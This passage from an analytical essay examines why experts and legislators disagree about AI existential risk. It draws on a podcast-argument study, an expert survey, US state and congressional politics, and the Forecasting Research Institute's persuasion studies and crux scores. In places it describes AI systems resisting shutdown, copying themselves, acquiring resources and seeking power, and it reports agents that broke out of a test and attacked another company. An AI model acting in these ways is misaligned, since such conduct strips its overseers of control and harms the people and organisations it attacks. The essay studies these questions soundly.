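The models then searched for contradictory premises and labelled each contradiction by type. They also separated *root* differences from those that would disappear if the two speakers settled another disagreement. The table gives each type's average share of the root differences between two speakers, for existential risk and two other subjects.

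| Type of root difference | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Facts made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk but only 19.0% of the root differences. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root differences. So the guests relied heavily on facts their opponents did not dispute, and disagreed more about what would happen next and why. Koçak and colleagues conclude that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts", which is too strong for existential risk, where facts account for almost one in five root differences.

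The disagreement about jobs is mostly about the future. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks a change that benefits people on average may still harm some badly enough to call for urgent action.

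Values matter most in the arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversation with an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but thinks human contact is preferable, so another study of loneliness would probably not change his mind. However, the models found only 255 pairs with a contradiction on this subject, so the high share for values could be due to chance.

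### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about as much as two experts can. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99% and LeCun has put it below 1%, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

On a podcast, LeCun said the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. He expects engineers to build a system as smart as a cat first and work up from there, adding safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. He also expects many groups to have powerful AI, so people could use good systems to stop rogue ones. He said new technologies have always led people to develop countermeasures.

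Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. The software would also be rewriting itself, so nobody could fully verify it, and people might not be able to recover from even one failure.

The models found seven contradictions between these arguments and classified three as roots:

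- *Forecast:* Will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?
- *Causal:* Could good AI systems stop rogue ones in time to recover from the damage?
- *Factual:* Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The models classified the other four disagreements as ones that would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the forecast. One of the four is about whether built-in rules can guarantee that an AI system obeys people. That classification seems wrong for this one, because Yampolskiy objects that nobody can fully verify a system that rewrites itself, and that would be just as true of a system that took fifty years to build.

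Koçak and colleagues say the three roots of the disagreement can be studied. Researchers can measure how fast AI improves and test AI defenders against AI attackers. It is harder to think of a study that would show whether past countermeasures are a good guide to an unprecedented disaster.

LeCun also claimed that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer. This claim about marginal risk is the easiest part of his argument to test. By 2025 several AI companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help a novice with such weapons. But Yampolskiy's argument does not depend on biological weapons, so he and LeCun would still disagree about control even if LeCun conceded the point.

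LeCun and Yampolskiy may also disagree about how much safety is enough. LeCun says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both could be right, since people manage the risks of flying without any guarantee. Whether to require a guarantee or accept manageable risk is partly a value judgment. Koçak and colleagues say that, because both men consider extinction unacceptable, they do not disagree about values. But the models extracted no evaluative premises from either argument, so they had no values to compare.

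### How far the podcast study can be trusted

The podcast study covers disagreement about the size of a risk much better than disagreement about priorities. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists and pessimists on the same subject and told the models to ignore differences in emphasis. They would therefore not have compared a guest who prioritized extinction with one who prioritized biased algorithms.

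In one pair of statements, the economist Paul Krugman said that automation was no worse a threat than past changes in work, and Andrew Ng said that talk of superintelligence distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models classified these conclusions as conflicting but identified no conflicting premises, because Krugman was talking about the pace of automation and Ng about which problems deserve attention. Ng's point was a version of the distraction argument, which the method could not analyse.

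The choice of podcast adds to this problem, because guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk and only 50 about bias, fairness and discrimination. A podcast with more AI ethics researchers as guests might have produced more disagreements about values.

People may also give public reasons that differ from their real ones. A guest who dislikes regulation might prefer to criticise a forecast because that sounds more scientific. Koçak and colleagues reply that they used the models to look for unstated values, and that people with opposing views who worked together for months in an adversarial collaboration also attributed the disagreement mainly to differences over forecasts and causes. The reply is reasonable, but using a model to fill in the premises an argument needs cannot reveal a motive that the argument leaves out.

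The models make mistakes. On existential risk, the DeepSeek and Anthropic models found the same contradiction about 74% of the time, and both matched the final decision on whether it was a root 72.5% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the comparisons that produced the percentages. The 9,182 pairs are also not fully independent. Each optimistic conclusion appears in about a hundred pairs, so one badly summarised argument could affect all of them. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they calculated their margins of error.

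The five types also have no separate category for disagreements about the standard of evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen objected on the podcast that nobody can test the arguments for existential risk, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. Koçak and colleagues treated such disputes as evaluative in the few cases they had to settle by hand. They acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief, though this distinction matters a great deal in the dispute over regulation.

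Still, coding errors alone can't easily explain the gap between 11% for values and 66% for causes and forecasts. Prominent people who argue publicly about whether AI could destroy humanity mostly argue about how AI will behave. This supports Brennan's view of that question, but evidence may not settle it soon, because many of the causal claims are about machines that do not exist yet.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

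Pessimists on the podcast most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for people in its plans. Optimists replied that nobody has a credible way to build one soon, or that a machine designed by people would have no drive to dominate. Field found a similar split in a survey of 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Field suggests many of the sceptics are simply unfamiliar with AI safety research.

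Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. About 78% of those who replied agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Concern about catastrophe in general is therefore a poor way to tell the two groups apart.

Field also asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field writes in the summary that 21% of respondents had heard of it, but according to the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

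Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

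People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so these figures do not show that learning the concepts makes people more worried. Someone who joins a group of safety researchers may also pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from colleagues. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey. This group's average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests it has only seven people. A few very worried people who know all the terms could produce much of a weak correlation.

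Knowing a term is also different from accepting the idea behind it. Of the respondents, 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least one respondent in seven must have believed this without being familiar with the term "instrumental convergence".

Field did run an experiment that could show whether reading changes minds. Each respondent received one of four short texts at random:

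- a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the readings had no statistically significant effect. The experiment was too small to rule one out, since only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for studying a subject. The result still counts against the hope that a single well-chosen article will persuade sceptics.

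If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, people who know the subject well should mostly agree. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts, all of whom took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and found that they did not:

- Seven thought to some degree that an AI with the wrong goals might take over, while two explicitly rejected this account.
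- Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different.
- They disagreed about whether the greater danger came from open models or from those of the big AI companies.
- Some considered the campaign for a pause in AI development a mistake.

McLean did not raise every subject with everyone, so these numbers are rough. The sample also included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and several of the experts criticised. Including its researchers would probably have widened the disagreement.

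### Employers and funding

People who earn their living from AI may have a reason to play down its dangers. On the podcast, speakers from industry were less pessimistic than academics. Koçak and colleagues estimated the difference across all subjects, controlling for topic, date and the speaker's gender. Engineers and researchers in industry had about 55% lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion. Industry leaders had about 43% lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion, and about 60% higher odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a neutral one.

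In Field's survey, industry and academic respondents differed little on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27, and safety researchers 1.57. But industry respondents were the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The industry averages appear to come from only 14 people, so they may not represent the industry as a whole.

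These results show that a person's job helps predict their opinion, but optimists may be more willing to work for AI companies. Safety researchers have incentives too, because they could lose funding if governments and donors decided the danger was small. To find out whether jobs change opinions, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed employers. Neither Field nor Koçak and colleagues recorded who funded the people they studied, so their results cannot show whether research grants have a similar effect.

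### How AI became a party issue

Legislators have to answer to parties and voters as well as judge the evidence. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, about a year before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Only about 2% of those they contacted took part, and Republicans were over-represented.

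Among the legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of these legislators were already concerned about the risks, so more research showing that the risks were real would not have settled whether the government should respond with binding rules.

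Jacobson and colleagues also studied how three states passed laws on AI. They identified four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which policy they propose, who supports or opposes it, and which older political fight it resembles.

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents questioned whether racial bias was really a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule that the public must be able to inspect how the software works, and the bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill. Bail insurers make money when defendants need bail, so software that helps courts release people without it threatens their business. The industry lobbied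 for regulation for reasons that had little to do with AI research.

Making a policy stricter can weaken agreement on it, as happened in Illinois. A 2019 law required employers to tell job applicants if they used AI to analyse video interviews, and both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but some opponents saw the reporting as a burden on small businesses.

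Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing in 2021 on a party-line vote. Insurers testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a law limiting facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help the parties agree, and in their survey both parties ranked academics second among the groups worth listening to on ethical questions. But the facial recognition law did not regulate private insurers, and the developers who opposed it had little experience of lobbying, so Republicans might have supported it without hearing from academics.

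Agreement on a weak law can also hide a disagreement about stronger ones. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that a Democrat might support a disclosure rule as a first step towards stronger rules, while a Republican might support it to prevent them. If so, the agreement would end as soon as someone proposed a stronger rule. The study covers only laws that passed, so it may miss cases in which party conflict stopped a bill.

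Opinions on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Its reporter built a database of members' statements and bills, and found that Democrats generally want more safeguards while most Republicans prefer a hands-off approach. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said that much of the earlier cooperation had stopped during his three years in Congress. But the political scientist Heonuk Ha told the Niskanen Center for *Making AI policy* (2025) that Democrats in Congress had been more active than Republicans in promoting AI, so wanting safeguards does not necessarily mean being hostile to it.

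### China, industry and voters

Competition with China can change a legislator's vote without changing their view of the danger. The licensing law that Maya and Tom considered had an expected benefit of $10 billion and a cost of $8 billion, assuming it would prevent half of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a legislator thinks Chinese companies would build the same systems anyway, so an American law would prevent only a quarter of the damage. The expected benefit falls to $5 billion, which is less than the law costs. Evidence that China would accept similar limits might change this legislator's vote, but evidence about the chance of a disaster would have to raise the estimate from 2% to more than 3.2% to make the law worth its cost.

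Members of Congress who take advanced AI seriously worry about different things. A forum post called *What Washington Says About AGI* used a language model to score members' public statements, including how much they cited rivalry with China, and identified roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. Of these, Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also concerned about safety, while Rick Crawford, a Republican, did not discuss existential risk. Legislators could therefore accept the same forecast of AI's capabilities and still support different laws.

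Industry can influence legislators partly because legislators have few experts of their own. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's research and budget offices have lost 45% of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. Members who cannot check a technical claim have to decide whom to trust. In the state survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own expertise, so the parties also disagree about how to become better informed.

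Voters seem less divided than their representatives. Penta's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, a consultancy's summary of opinion polls, reports a 12-percentage-point gap between the parties on requiring a safety review before companies release new models. Jacobson and colleagues found a 29-point gap when they asked state legislators about formal regulation, although the questions and dates differed. Voters also care about AI for reasons that safety and ethics researchers seldom study, such as the effect of data centres on electricity bills. A legislator might restrict a data centre because of electricity bills without having any opinion about extinction or bias.

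Some disagreements are about who should regulate. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed preferred a combination of federal and state rules. An aide who thinks AI is very dangerous could still oppose a state law because it would conflict with laws elsewhere, and testing a model could not resolve that objection.

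Party does not determine every vote. Republican senator Josh Hawley has joined Blumenthal in proposing a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). By September 2026, members of both parties were proposing measures in response to fears that developers could lose control of their models (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). They were reacting to actual cyberattacks, which are much easier to explain to voters than forecasts.

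## Whether experts change their minds when they examine the evidence together

Surveys and podcasts record opinions people already hold. To find out whether shared evidence changes those opinions, researchers have to question the same people before and after they examine it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought together people who disagree about extinction risk, first in a tournament and then in a more intensive study.

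### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated how likely AI and other threats were to wipe out humanity by 2100. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

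The two groups were often closer on near-term questions, where both underestimated how fast AI would progress. Experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that systems capable of winning the competition existed by 2025. A follow-up in September 2025 reportedly found that progress had been underestimated more widely. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondhand account, superforecasters had assigned a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that came true.

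These misses are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk, because someone can expect rapid progress and still expect people to stay in control.

Some critics doubted that the tournament was a good test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI designed its next study partly to test whether he was right.

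### Eight weeks of discussion

The second study, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions that bear on their dispute. FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom FRI expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended some of them.

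Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky on AI and the importance of this century, and most also attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

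| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

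Even the concerned group's movement is weak evidence that discussion works. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and the extinction statement appeared as it was ending. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as FRI had defined it, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so there is no way to tell how much of the five-point fall the discussions caused.

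In a study later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) considered four explanations for the lack of agreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the long run, or they disagreed about something deeper than AI.

### Did the two groups understand each other?

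At the end of the project, FRI asked participants to name the best arguments on each side, and the answers were mostly accurate. Concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that extinction would require many unlikely things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard. Sceptics could explain why AI systems with different goals might all resist being switched off, and why companies might cut corners on safety.

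However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that *survival* would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This argument directly answers the sceptics' main reason for optimism.

Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people who can repeat an argument may still not have taken it seriously, and the concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. But Alexander's explanation looks much less likely than it did after the tournament, because the sceptics had studied the arguments for weeks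 and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, they would soon find out who was right. FRI and the participants therefore collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about what might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

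A good crux has to be reasonably likely and has to change someone's mind. An alien invasion might transform a person's view of the future, but almost nobody expects to learn anything from waiting for one. FRI measured both qualities together as the *value of information*. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the risk is *p* and would become *q* after some piece of news. The size of the change is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

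where ln is the natural logarithm. *D* is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. The logarithm makes a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would if one simply subtracted the percentages. If the event has probability *c*, the value of information is

*c* × *D*(*q*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*<sub>no</sub>, *p*)

In one of FRI's examples, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and says her estimate would rise to 28% if they did. If they do not, it should fall to about 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. *D* is about 0.018 if the event happens and 0.006 if it does not, so the value of information is about 0.010.

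To put that number in context, FRI compared it with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is about 0.50 for someone who starts out thinking it 20% likely. The crux is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, which is about as good as the concerned group's top questions about 2030.

Some widely discussed events would have little effect on forecasts of catastrophe. One question was whether, by 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would have relied on AI and a security breach would have killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve, a sceptic (all the participants' names are aliases), gave this a 15% chance. According to data published by the Forecasting Research Institute, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not it happened. The median participant in each group would also have learned practically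 nothing from the answer. Such cyberattacks might persuade a legislator to regulate AI without changing either side's view of the risk of extinction.

The table shows how several events would affect each group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
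|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates of the risk have halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
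| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

### The crux that would help most

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. FRI therefore used a second score, the *value of discrimination*, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It calculated this score for all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

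The most useful crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs. The second most useful crux, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, ranked first for seven.

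The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. This is how they expected to react:

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that the evaluator would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. FRI combined these by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives about 22.2%. The expected difference between them after the answer is known is then

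0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction, from 22.7 points to 21.48, or 5.35% of the disagreement. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale like the one above, and they seem to have applied the percentage from that scale to the 22.7 points. Either way, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would leave about 95% of this disagreement in place.

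If the evaluator found dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the other possibility, in which years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that proof of danger will unite the field.

Blake was unusually unresponsive, though. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but this barely affects the score because the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. Low scores are partly unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would justify an estimate above 0.1%. A low score therefore shows that people do not *expect* to change their minds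 much, but they could still change them a lot if something they thought very unlikely happened.

Pairs also varied widely around the median. Answering the same question would be expected to remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, who was concerned. It would make no difference for many other pairs, and a few would disagree more. Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner than expected, while others thought it would show that evaluators were doing their job in time for people to respond.

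### Have the events of 2026 answered the question?

This crux comes true only if METR, or a project with similar aims, concludes by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. The events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, do not meet these conditions on their own.

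The attack does not meet these conditions by itself. Breaking into a company's systems may show that an AI can acquire some of what it needs, but it does not show that the AI can copy itself or survive a determined attempt to switch it off. An evaluator would also have to conclude that models had all three abilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study pointed out that one reading of the criteria would be much harder to satisfy than other readings for models that run only on specialised hardware, because a human team would need several engineers to do the same thing.

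A closer match is the question of whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop after it has sought power. The listed examples of seeking power include hacking on its own initiative. Stopping a group of agents might not count as disabling the system, but even if it did, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

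### Whose change of mind would count

Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and concerned participants wanted to know whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried.

The concerned group would pay some attention to the superforecasters, but the median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers. Gus, a sceptic, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him. If they could not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later unless he knew why they had changed their minds.

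This made the question about alignment researchers the most divisive. Riley put the risk at 30% and would cut this to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire put the risk at one in a billion and would keep it there either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley would probably become more worried and the gap would grow.

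Participants need not have been deferring blindly to their friends. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But relying on trusted people makes it harder for a panel of experts to settle the dispute. If only one side trusts the experts, their conclusion could change that side's views but not the other's, even if the experts had good reasons.

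### Agreement about timing, danger and policy

The groups agreed much more about when powerful AI would arrive than about what it would do. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance of happening by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Most sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress would not necessarily bring the groups' estimates of the danger together.

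Sceptics did expect a much longer delay before such machines displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median forecast for when this would happen was 2450, compared with 2045 among concerned participants. Sceptics argued that many important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

FRI found more agreement when it asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant thought there was a 40% chance of at least one of them, and the median sceptic said 30%. But the concerned participants put the risk before 2100 at 35%, while the sceptics put it at 7.6% and placed most of the risk later.

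Agreement about the next thousand years may not help much with a law that a parliament has to vote on this year. The agreement also depends on counting very different disasters together. When FRI asked only about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. Nobody has a record of accurate predictions over a thousand years, so the totals may be similar only because people who are very unsure about the distant future tend to choose middling numbers.

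Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. FRI asked how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group was itself split, six to five.

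FRI did not systematically ask participants which policies they supported, so the study cannot show whether their views on regulation converged. The two groups' forecasts of what governments would do differed widely. The median concerned participant thought there was an 80% chance that by 2030 the United States would require tests before deployment, compared with 10% for the median sceptic.

People with very different estimates may still want the same policy. Gus considered even a 1% risk high. Another sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity deserved the same response from governments as a 25% chance. Maya and Tom, the legislators in the earlier example, voted together whenever the risk was above both their thresholds. If many sceptics think this way, closing the gap between 1% and 25% may matter less than finding policies both groups would already accept.

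### Two ways of judging a forecast

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Sceptics were surprised by the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants were surprised by the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines much smarter than themselves.

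Sceptics gave more weight to history, in which most changes are slow and most predictions of doom turn out to be wrong. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments about how advanced AI would behave, because they thought history was a poor guide to something so new, though they used some historical examples, such as the extinction of large mammals after people arrived on most continents. The sceptics doubted that anyone could predict the future by linking several steps, even if each one looked plausible.

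This complicates the podcast study, in which Koçak and colleagues traced most of the disagreement about extinction to forecasts and causes. Research should help when two people's forecasts differ because one of them has missed a fact, but if they differ because the two people trust different methods, a new fact may not change either forecast.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side should find the result more worrying. One said that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good records of prediction. He added that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, since people working to prevent extinction would be among the most important in history if they were right. His point about prediction records is fair, but its strength depends on how well a record in geopolitics carries over to AI, and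 superforecasters had predicted AI benchmark results poorly.

Another reader suggested that the concerned group might rely on theory only because it was predicting a break with the past. People who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, but anyone predicting a change has to explain why it would happen. If so, the groups may not have different styles of thinking. FRI would have to study the same people in an unrelated dispute to find out.

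### Can people predict what would change their minds?

The crux scores all depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. One question described two AI disasters within three years of each other, the first killing at least 10,000 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and the second at least ten times worse. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question. It fell to 17%, below the estimate they had started with before considering the disasters, when they spent about an hour. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

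Concerned participants also underestimated how much politics would affect their estimates. They mostly said that new AI policies would change their estimates only a little. But during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

The second example offers some hope that shared evidence can help, because real events changed these participants' views more than they had predicted. It also suggests that experts should be careful about promising in advance how they will interpret a result. Agreeing in advance on a *policy*, as the seventeen academics proposed in 2024, may be more practical, since a rule can take effect whether or not anyone's estimate has changed.

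With only 22 participants, few of the differences between cruxes are statistically reliable. FRI also chose people who disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. AI researchers with less extreme views might have changed their views more. The study did not cover bias, discrimination or other harms that AI ethics researchers study, so it does not show whether working together would reduce the dispute over priorities.

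### What one evening can do

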